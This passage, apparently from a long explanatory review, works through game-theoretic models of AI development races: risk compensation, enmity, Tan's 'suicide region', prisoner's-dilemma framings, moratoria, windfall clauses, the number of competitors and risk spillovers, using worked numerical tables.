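The table uses the same illustration, with both states at level 2. The basic version still has a 1% risk of disaster per attempt, but researchers gradually make the advanced version safer. The last two columns show the chance that the race ends in disaster.

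| Risk per attempt, advanced version | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 12% | 3.7% | 27% |
| 8% | 18% | 18% |
| 4% | 9% | 9% |
| 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

At an enmity of 0.5, both states use the basic version until the advanced version's risk per attempt falls below about 8.4%. Both then switch, because each prefers the advanced version's better odds and the first turn. Lowering that risk from 12% to 8% therefore raises the total risk from 3.7% to 18%. The total exceeds 8% because both states may make attempts over several periods.

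After the switch there is no stronger version left to move up to, so every further improvement lowers the total risk. But researchers have to bring the risk per attempt below about 1.7% before the race is as safe as it was at the start.

At an enmity of 0.9, losing is so bad that the states switch much earlier, at a risk of about 13.8% per attempt. They are already using the advanced version at 12%, so lowering the risk to 8% cuts the total risk from 27% to 18%. Safety research starts to reduce the total risk sooner under high enmity because the states have already given up their restraint, but higher enmity does not make the race safer in any row of the table.

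Stafford and colleagues give an example in which one state is behind and enmity is 0.3. If the strongest version available to each state has a risk below about 17%, both states deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, only the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, even though its basic version is no more dangerous than before. It does so because it now expects both states to use the basic version if the laggard catches up.

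Stafford and colleagues apply the idea to fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers had refrained from fielding these, fearing mistakes that would kill civilians or escalate a crisis. Partial progress on safety could persuade governments that the weapons were good enough to use while substantial risks remained. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing such progress until it is large, or work on making a less powerful version safer. In the illustration, halving the basic version's risk to 0.5% would halve the total risk in the top row, because the states would keep using that version.

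### How likely is full compensation?

The sudden jumps in the table occur because there are only two versions to choose between. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, by the same three researchers and two others, in which developers choose from a continuous range. In that model, competition can still cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But a net increase in risk requires restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

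*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that full compensation can occur without a rival. A single AI laboratory may respond to safety work by increasing its system's capabilities so much that the chance of a catastrophe rises. This can happen if the laboratory prefers having no AI to a catastrophe and safety concerns are keeping its system's capabilities far below the level it would otherwise choose. The essay gives aviation as a comparison. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from recklessness.

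A reader of the essay questioned whether this applies to AI today. Developers who are already going nearly as fast as they can have no restraint to give up, so safety work reduces risk. The author agreed that developers showed little restraint at the time but thought this could change as systems became more dangerous. Developers also take time to react to a safety improvement, and until they do, it lowers the risk.

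In these arguments, the direction of the effect depends on whether developers are holding back a stronger system because of its dangers, which observers can partly check. If developers are holding one back, a modest improvement in its safety could lead to its release.

### Assumptions about waiting and trust

In Stafford and colleagues' model, both states always know each other's level. In a real race, the leader may not know whether its rival is capable enough to gamble, and the country that is behind may not know how far behind it is. We can therefore learn little from their results about races in which progress is hidden.

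The states also respond only to current knowledge levels, so they cannot promise restraint in return for restraint, punish earlier recklessness or make the kind of trade that *The IAEA Solution* relies on.

In the model, learning is free and happens at a fixed rate, so states cannot speed it up by spending more or save money by leaving the race. A state can therefore become safer by waiting, without extra spending, which is optimistic if safety research lags behind or needs its own funding. Stafford and colleagues find largely similar results when even the highest knowledge level leaves some danger. Both main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the leader then has no reason to act early to prevent its rival's accident.

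## How do the size of the prize and doubt about it affect safety?

The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues combines the value of winning, the loss when a rival wins and the harm from a disaster into one number, enmity. This number does not account for the chance that nobody can build the technology. Later models treat these quantities separately, and their results differ on whether a worse disaster makes a race safer.

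### What goes into enmity

Suppose a team values a safe win at 10, a rival's safe win at 4 and a disaster at −10. Rescaling these values so that a win is 1 and a disaster is 0, as in the 2013 model, gives

enmity = (win − rival's win) / (win − disaster) = 6/20 = 0.3.

The table starts from this case and makes one change at a time. The last column applies the 2013 formula to a leader with a lead of 0.2 when capabilities are public.

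| Change | Win | Rival's win | Disaster | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | −10 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Winning is worth more | 20 | 4 | −10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Losing is worse | 10 | −4 | −10 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Disaster is worse | 10 | 4 | −50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Even odds that nobody can build it | 5 | 2 | −5 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The race becomes more dangerous if the prize that only the winner gets is bigger or the loser's fate is worse. But a worse potential disaster makes the race safer, because losing to a rival then matters less by comparison.

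Doubt about whether the prize exists doesn't affect safety in the 2013 model, because it shrinks all the stakes equally. Bova and colleagues rely on this when they apply the model to firms that think transformative AI is unlikely. But the teams in the model pay nothing to take part. If they had to spend money first, doubt would lower their expected return and could keep some of them out.

### How a rival destroys the value of waiting

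A firm can spend 100 on a project that will be worth either 200 or 40, with equal odds. If it invests now, it expects a profit of 20. If it can wait a year to learn the project's value, it will invest only in the good case and expects a profit of 50. Economists call the right to wait a real option, and it tends to be worth more when the investment is more uncertain.

If there is a 60% chance that a rival will take the market during that year, waiting is worth only 20, the same as investing immediately. If the chance is higher, the firm should invest before it knows what the project is worth.

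Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work. In the model, which Tan revised in May 2026, either of two players can deploy AGI at any time. Its value V varies randomly. The chance π that it is safe rises with the time spent on safety research. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and if the AGI is safe, the other player gets a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

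going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

If π = 0.8, I = 8, S = 0, D = 100 and V = 20, the expected payoff is −12 for going first and −20 for going second. Going first is better by 8, although it still brings an expected loss. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −32 and −40, and going first is still better by 8.

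Tan derives three thresholds for V. The last two columns apply them to the same example.

| What happens above the threshold | Formula | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going first beats going second | I / [(1 − 2S)π] | 10 | 10 |
| The first player gains on average | [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π] | 35 | 60 |
| The two players together gain | [I + 2(1 − π)D] / π | 60 | 110 |

Tan calls the range between the top two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, players deploy at an expected loss because they fear being second. A worse disaster makes the region wider.

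### What if both players wait?

The cancellation depends on comparing going first with going second, which assumes that someone is about to deploy. If neither player deploys, there is no disaster, and each gets 0 in the example instead of −12 or −20. In a nuclear standoff, which Tan uses as a comparison, a country that does not strike keeps the peace, so the damage from war counts fully against striking first.

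The next table uses Tan's payoffs with D = 100 for a game in which both players choose once, at the same time. If both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who goes first.

| Value V | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Wait | Wait | No race |
| 10 to 35 | Wait | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 35 to 60 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 60 | Deploy | Deploy | Both gain on average |

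The suicide region is a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, so both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. Raising D, the harm from a disaster, to 200 moves the region's upper boundary from 35 to 60, which turns the game at a value of 40 from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which players may deploy at a loss, but also the range in which they could safely trust each other to wait.

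Trust may be hard to maintain over time. If both players know that one of them will deploy next year, each wants to deploy slightly sooner, and then slightly sooner than that. This reasoning can bring deployment forward until V is only 10. Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. However, the paper compares payoffs at a single moment and does not calculate the value of waiting, so its thresholds do not depend on how uncertain V is.

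### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) used it to model two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of AGI development.

Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives A and the other receives B. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from misuse, loss of control or conflict. Against a careful rival, accelerating raises a country's expected share of the rewards by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

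(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. If the rival has already accelerated, c is the same whatever a country does, as in Tan's cancellation, so the country accelerates too.

Several other authors, cited by Roussel and colleagues, argue that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint would serve both sides. Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when both sides hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' model, someone still builds AGI. If restraint instead means that nobody builds it, both countries keep the status quo.

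The table gives one country's payoffs for A = 10 and B = 2, with x so close to zero that a country racing alone always wins. In the last column, a world without AGI is worth 8 to each country.

| Choices | AGI arrives anyway, c = 3 | AGI arrives anyway, c = 5 | A joint pause stops AGI, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| This country races alone | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| The rival races alone | −1 | −3 | −1 |
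| Both race | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Coordination game |

The first and last columns differ only in the value of holding back together. Raising it from 6 to 8 removes the temptation to race alone, even though the danger is the same.

If a joint pause stops the technology, racing alone is worthwhile only if (1 − p) times the gain from winning exceeds p times the loss from a disaster. Here p is the chance that AGI causes a disaster, and the gain and loss are measured against a world without AGI. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone stops being worthwhile once p reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm from losing the race does not appear in this rule, because a rival that has really paused cannot win, but it still affects how much a country risks by trusting a rival that might cheat.

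A verified worldwide halt would fit the last column. A slowdown by two governments while research continues is closer to the first two columns. Many real proposals fall between these cases, since a temporary pause only delays the outcome of the race.

### When would a moratorium serve a country's own interests?

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically important task. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C in a disaster. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm to each state from losing control. A state's safety level is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. σ measures uncertainty.

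Let P be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause as well when

C ≥ W[1 − exp(−0.15/σ)]P/0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, the state prefers to pause only when

C ≥ 0.85W[exp(0.15/σ) − 1]P/0.15 − 1.

The table applies both conditions to two equally capable states. A C of 2 means the loss from a disaster is twice the value of a safe win.

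| W | σ | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

In the middle range, the states face a coordination game. When one state has a lead of 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, no value of C produces a coordination game. Both states race if C is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

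The 15% risk of racing is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. In this model, cutting safety less also means gaining less speed. With a 5% risk, the 1.6 in the first row becomes 2.9, so a disaster would have to be worse for pausing to make sense.

Rescaling Roussel and colleagues' payoffs gives an enmity of W/(1 + C), so raising C, which makes a disaster worse, has the same effect as lowering enmity. A C above 1 is therefore less of a departure from the 2013 model than they suggest. Their σ is also not new, since it equals 1/m, where m is the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. It represents luck in the race, not doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, as they describe it, because one of the two states always wins in their formulas.

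One state always wins in this model, so even a joint "moratorium" ends with one state building superintelligence safely. The model therefore supports mutual caution more directly than it supports a permanent ban, under which neither state would get the prize.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a disaster against supremacy. Governments' estimate of W may also have risen.

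### Doubt about when AGI will arrive

Abraham and colleagues also let the race continue over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each one. Until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI, and these can change the incentives.

In the first column of the previous RAND-style table, racing alone brings 1 more than holding back. If careful development earns 0.2 more than fast development in each round without AGI, and countries commit to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when AGI has less than about a 17% chance of arriving per round. Believing that the prize is far off encourages restraint, because countries expect to enjoy the returns from careful work for longer.

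If fast development instead earns 0.2 more, delay has the opposite effect. In the column with c = 5, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is above about 17%. When AGI seems distant, profits from faster releases outweigh the fear of an eventual disaster.

### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not be enough to make developers cooperate, though many people expect it to frighten them into doing so. The disaster might raise the players' estimate of D, but D does not affect whether going first beats going second.

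A warning could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls this extra motive to go first the "saviour premium" and finds it in public statements by the heads of several AI companies. Suppose a player rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 76%. In the earlier example, this lowers the value at which it deploys from 10 to 5. If a warning then doubles its estimate of D, that value falls to zero.

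But players might also learn from a disaster that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for both players, the threshold rises from 10 to 16, so they wait somewhat longer. Tan adds that a severe enough warning could work indirectly, by leading governments to change the payoffs.

### Making the first player pay

One such change is a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys, so it does not cancel out. With S = 0, Tan finds that a penalty of 2D for an unsafe deployment raises the deployment threshold to the level that is best for both players together. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 10 to 60. A penalty of 100 would raise it to 35, the original break-even point for the first player.

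Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Tan's formula, however, applies the penalty only when the AGI is unsafe. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect in the example as a 20% chance of losing 200. Smaller deposits would also help, but a player who expects total dominance might accept the loss.

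### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the second player a share of the prize. The share needed to reach the joint optimum is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

or about 42% in the example. It approaches half as the disaster gets worse. With an equal split, going first never beats going second, because the first player alone pays I.

Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with monitoring. Monitoring can calm a race if it shows that a rival is far from ready, but it could provoke a last-minute sprint if it shows that the rival is nearly ready. Sharing the prize would make that sprint less tempting.

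A windfall clause would share the prize more widely. Firms would promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the 2013 model. Let τ be the share pledged and d the donation enmity, which measures, on the same scale as enmity, how bad a firm considers it for the money to go to those causes instead of to itself. The clause lowers enmity from e to

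e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The table shows their main case of two firms with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. Its values come from the formulas for public capabilities, assuming d = 0.3.

| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

Firms give up money but gain from the lower risk. Before they know who is ahead, they do better by pledging everything if d is below about 0.42. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67, because the race is more dangerous and they gain more from reducing the risk. They would then accept the clause even if they would rather see a rival win than donate the money.

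A leader may still agree to a pledge after capabilities become known. If it would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6, pledging about 49% is enough to make it fully safe, and its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.85. A leader that is already fully safe would lower its expected payoff by joining.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has joined, so that firms don't wait for others to sign. Enforcement is harder, since a firm that wins such a prize might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize, which is plausible for profits but much less so for the military supremacy that states may be racing for.

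### Taxes and government purchases

A tax on the winner's profits also narrows the gap between winning and losing. In the first example of this section, cutting the value of a win from 10 to 6 lowers enmity from 0.3 to about 0.13. A government could reward caution directly by setting a lower rate for safer systems, but it would need a reliable way to measure safety. It would also need other countries to cooperate, or developers might move abroad. A tax does little to restrain a government that is in the race.

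Governments could instead make second place more valuable, for example by buying useful but less powerful systems from several developers. Raising the value of a rival's win from 4 to 7 would lower enmity to 0.15. However, the 2013 model fixes the number of teams and their capabilities. If developers can choose how much to invest, a consolation prize also makes entering the race more attractive and could bring the dangerous technology sooner, whereas a tax discourages investment.

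## Does each extra competitor add risk?

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, though there is an exception. Two later models give nearly opposite results from each other on extra competitors, mainly because they differ in how one developer's carelessness affects the rest.

### The exception in the 2013 model

The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if enmity is 1 and μ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10. With n teams, a team whose capability is above n is completely safe, and a weaker one takes some risk. A disaster is therefore possible only if all n teams have capabilities below n, which has probability (n/10)ⁿ. In that case, the winner's average risk is 1/(n + 1). The fourth column of the table shows the product of these two values.

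| Teams | Chance that all are weak | Average risk if all are weak | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 33% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 25% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 8 | 17% | 11% | 1.9% | 32% |

Each team is less careful in a larger field. A team needs a capability of 2 to be completely safe when there are two teams, and 8 when there are eight. But a larger field is also more likely to contain at least one strong team, and the strongest team wins. Up to four teams, this second effect is larger, so adding teams lowers the risk. With eight teams, the risk is higher than with two.

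The exception is narrow, because at maximum enmity a third team lowers the risk only if μ is above about 5, where the risk with two teams is already down to about 5%. It also depends on capabilities being secret. If they are public, extra teams shrink the average lead, and the risk more than doubles when the number of teams rises from two to five. Armstrong and colleagues note that anyone who split up a team to reduce the danger would have to make sure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

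### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, each extra team brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others. But real laboratories compete for the same chips, researchers and investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring what the researchers call doom.

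A simplified, invented example shows why this can happen. Each of n equal firms spends a share x of its resources on speed, and x is also the probability that its AGI causes a disaster. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a disaster costs every firm 1. One firm then raises x by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of being first rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²x). Being first is worth 1 − x more than letting an equally careless rival be first, so the gain is ε(n − 1)(1 − x)/(n²x).
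2. The firm would have been first anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its AGI is now more dangerous by ε, and a disaster leaves it 2 worse off than a safe win. The cost is 2ε/n.
3. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

The risk rises from 20% with two firms to 25% with three and 29% with five. With more competitors, each firm is less likely to be the one that builds AGI, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness. The gain from extra speed also shrinks, but more slowly.

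### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the example, before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is worth (1 − x)/n − x to each firm. This is 0.2 with two firms, zero with three and about −0.14 with five. With more than three firms, each would prefer that nobody ever reached AGI, but they all keep racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their model. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that leaves the race still suffers if a rival causes a disaster, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. In this model, the number of firms alone can lead them to deploy at an expected loss. Players in Tan's suicide region also do so, but because of the value of AGI and the harm from a disaster.

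The critical size also determines the effect of extra resources. Suppose that firms in the example discount the future by 10% a year, and that spending the whole pool on speed would produce AGI in one year on average.

| Firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Disaster risk | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
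| 5 | −0.13 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | −0.22 | 29% | 31% |

With one or two firms, part of the reason to hurry is to enjoy a good outcome sooner. Firms with more resources will reach AGI soon anyway, so they can spend a larger share on safety. With five or ten firms, the outcome of AGI is bad on average, so each firm holds back a little to postpone it. If rivals have plenty of resources, one firm's restraint hardly delays AGI, and this motive weakens. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, while the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. In the example, the effect on risk is small unless there is only one firm.

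### Mergers, limits, commitments and a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can improve welfare, but only under some conditions. In the example, merging five firms into two cuts the risk from 27% to 22%. Limits on computing power or other resources lower the risk when there are many firms but can raise it when there are few, because constrained firms also cut back on safety. Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

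A firm can also gain by committing to go slower, if its rivals respond by slowing down. If one of the three firms in the discounted example commits to spending 22% of its resources on speed instead of 25%, the other two slow down to 24.6%, and all three are better off. But the rivals gain about seven times as much as the firm that made the commitment. If that firm committed to 10% instead, it would be worse off than if it had made no commitment.

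A government could accept that loss. If a public project that spends only 10% on speed replaces one of the three firms, the other two reduce their share spent on speed to 23%, and the risk falls from 25% to 21%. If the project enters as a fourth developer with its own resources, the private firms do not slow down, but the risk still drops to between 23% and 24% because the cautious project sometimes wins. So a public project reduces risk more if it draws resources away from private firms than if it adds new ones.

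### Pushing towards an unknown threshold

One of the three researchers had earlier reached a very different result about the number of competitors. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses an activity level, such as how much an AI system may do without human approval. Above some threshold, which nobody knows, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the highest level that any player chooses.

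If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player with activity level a wins with probability aᵅ divided by the sum of all players' aᵅ, so α measures decisiveness. Winning is worth b, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1.

A player below the highest level can become stronger without adding to the risk, so it raises its level. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, however much their attitudes differ. The player who values the prize most determines which levels are stable, because it is the first to be tempted higher. Suppose α is 30 and the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to activity. If two players both value the prize at 1% of the harm from a catastrophe, the safest equilibrium carries a risk of 7%. If one of them values it at 10%, that risk rises to 42%. The more careful player still matches the other's level, because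 choosing a lower one would not reduce the risk.

Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium, on the view that players would naturally coordinate on it. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, whatever the number of players. For the safest one, Polborn's formula gives a risk of

1 / [1 + n(n + b)/((n − 1)αb)].

The table applies it with b = 0.1 and α = 30, adds a correction, and assumes that complete recklessness would carry a 60% risk.

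| Players | Polborn's formula | Corrected for large jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 21% | 34% |

The correction is necessary because the formula only rules out gains from small increases in activity. When there are many players, one can gain from a large increase even if it would not gain from a small one. For example, with ten players and a risk of 21%, a player that raises its activity by 10% increases its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, while the risk rises only to 23%. The last column shows the lowest risk at which no player would gain from an increase of any size. Risk is still highest with two players, but adding more lowers it much less than the formula implies.

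Polborn's explanation is that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". A player at the highest level bears the full danger of going further, whether there are two players or ten. But the reward for going slightly further shrinks as the number of players grows, because each player starts with a smaller chance of winning.

This comparison assumes that the most eager player stays the same when others join. But a real entrant could be more eager than anyone already in the race, and that can raise the risk. If two players each value the prize at 5% of the harm from a catastrophe, the risk is 27%. Adding a third who values it at 10% raises the risk to 40%.

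The size of the prize matters too. Polborn proves the result for a prize worth no more than the harm from a catastrophe. If the prize is worth five times that harm and α is 1, a third player raises the risk from 26% to 29%. With three players, each expects a smaller share of a very large prize and so has less to lose.

### Whose carelessness causes the disaster?

The next table uses the simplified example from earlier to isolate the source of the disagreement. It leaves out discounting and keeps the prize, the harm and the contest the same, changing only the rule for what causes a disaster from column to column. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the first and third rules as alternatives in its model of AI competition. The second rule is Polborn's.

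| Developers | Only the winner can cause it | The most careless developer sets the risk | Each can cause it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 14% | 27% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 29% | 12% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | 54% |

Under the first rule, a developer's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, which is less likely in a larger field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar dilution, in which adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same.

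Under the second rule, a developer that moves ahead of the rest always bears all the added danger, so it becomes more careful as its chance of winning the prize shrinks. Developers are exactly as careful under the third rule. With ten developers, each has only an 8% chance of causing a disaster, but these chances are independent, so the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 54%. The overall risk can therefore rise even as each developer becomes more careful.

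Resources matter less in the discounted example. If each new firm brought as many resources as each of the original two had, rather than all firms sharing a fixed pool, the risk with five firms would be 28% instead of 27%.

Whether an extra competitor adds risk depends on the kind of danger. Polborn's leading example is the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physics would be the same for every project, so once one bomb had proved safe, a second of the same power would add no risk. AI developers use similar methods and may likewise share a threshold beyond which nobody can control their systems. But they can also make separate mistakes in training, testing or security, and each additional developer adds another chance of such a mistake. Since both dangers are plausible, Polborn's result is weak grounds for welcoming more competitors.

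### What follows for merging projects

Merging two developers into one removes the rivalry altogether and has the clearest safety benefit of any merger in these models. But rivalry does not always speed up deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare two competing firms with two that maximise their joint profit. Competition can make the firms deploy too early, especially if being first brings a large advantage. But if their technologies carry the same risks and testing before release is unreliable, each may wait for the other to deploy first. Joint management could then lead to earlier deployment. This assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after release, which may be impossible in the worst cases.

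A merger that leaves several developers in the race has a less certain effect. It lowers the risk if only the winner can cause a disaster, or if each developer can cause one independently. Under Polborn's rule, it can raise the risk slightly unless it removes the most reckless developer. The number of rivals may also matter less when they can react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that two firms that can immediately see when the other stops will not push a dangerous technology beyond a certain limit, and the same reasoning extends to larger groups.

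These comparisons also treat a merger as if one competitor disappeared, although merged teams would normally be stronger than either was alone. In the 2013 model with public capabilities and maximum enmity, if two laggards merge and cut the lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the leader's safety level also falls by 0.4, even though there are fewer teams. A merger that extends the lead raises the leader's safety level.

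*Should there be just one western AGI project?*, by Davidson and Hadshar, considers a merger of all Western projects, which would still face competition from China. Pooling computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time to slow down later. But the merger could also prompt China to speed up or steal more, and the new project's bureaucracy might reduce the US lead. Such a merger could leave exactly two rivals, which is the most dangerous number in Polborn's model.

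Davidson and Hadshar also point out that teams inside one project could still race each other, while separate companies can compete on safety by examining each other's systems and publishing their research. They are very uncertain, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The race models leave out this concentration of power, so a merger that lowered the risk in all of them could still make a coup easier.

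## What happens when risks, safety work and discoveries spill over to rivals?

The 2013 model ignores most of the ways one developer's work affects its rivals. In practice, a losing laboratory's careless tests can still cause harm, its precautions can protect others, and its discoveries can help rivals catch up. Economists call such effects spillovers. They can make developers more or less careful, depending on how much of the benefit or harm they cause comes back to them.

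### When the loser's precautions count too

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their two-state model to races with several dangerous tests, some of which the eventual loser may carry out. The chance of avoiding a disaster becomes

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety matters, as in their basic model. At γ = 0.5 both states' safety matters equally.

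If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose

s = μ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)] / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

up to the usual ceiling of 1. As before, μ is the range of capabilities, e is enmity, and F(μ) − F(0) equals 1 when luck plays no part. The new term is the bracket in the numerator, which simplifies to 1 − e(1 − γ).

Suppose μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and luck plays no part. At γ = 1, the bracket is 1 and each state chooses a safety level of 0.8. At γ = 0.5, the bracket falls to 0.55 and the safety level to 0.44, so the disaster risk rises from 20% to 56%.

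To see why, suppose one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by the same amount as before, because γ has no effect on who wins.
2. At γ = 1, the cut matters only if the state wins, which happens half the time. The expected cost is 0.5ε.
3. At γ = 0.5, the cut makes the technology less safe by only ε/2, whoever wins. If the state wins, it bears this loss in full. If the rival wins, the state hardly minds, because a rival's safe success is worth only 0.1 to it. The expected cost is 0.275ε.

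Cutting corners brings the same advantage with little more than half the downside. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, since each state's precautions slow it down while part of the protection goes to its rival. They compare this to environmental policy, where governments since 1985 have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides. A country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur.

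A second effect appears when each state knows its own capability. At maximum enmity and without luck, a state's safety level falls from half its capability at γ = 1 to a third at γ = 0.5. If μ is 1.5, the risk rises from 50% to 75%. About half of that increase would occur even if neither state changed its behaviour, because the loser's safety now counts too, and the loser is usually the weaker and less careful state. The rest comes from both states taking fewer precautions. Simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the risk also rises as γ falls when capabilities are public.

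These results depend on averaging the two safety levels, so any weight given to the loser's level reduces the weight on the winner's. Suppose instead that each state can cause a disaster independently, so that the world is safe only if both states are. With μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and no information, each state would choose a safety level of 0.88, which is higher than in the basic model, and the overall risk would be 23% instead of 56%. Each state has more reason to be careful because its carelessness has its full effect even if it loses. Averaging suits a danger that depends on an industry's general standard of work, while the second rule better fits separate accidents, such as leaks from two laboratories. Under the second rule, the loser's tests add much less risk.

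### Why laboratories hurry when they share a hazard

Gan models spillovers of risk among three laboratories that choose how fast to go but whose safety effort is fixed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

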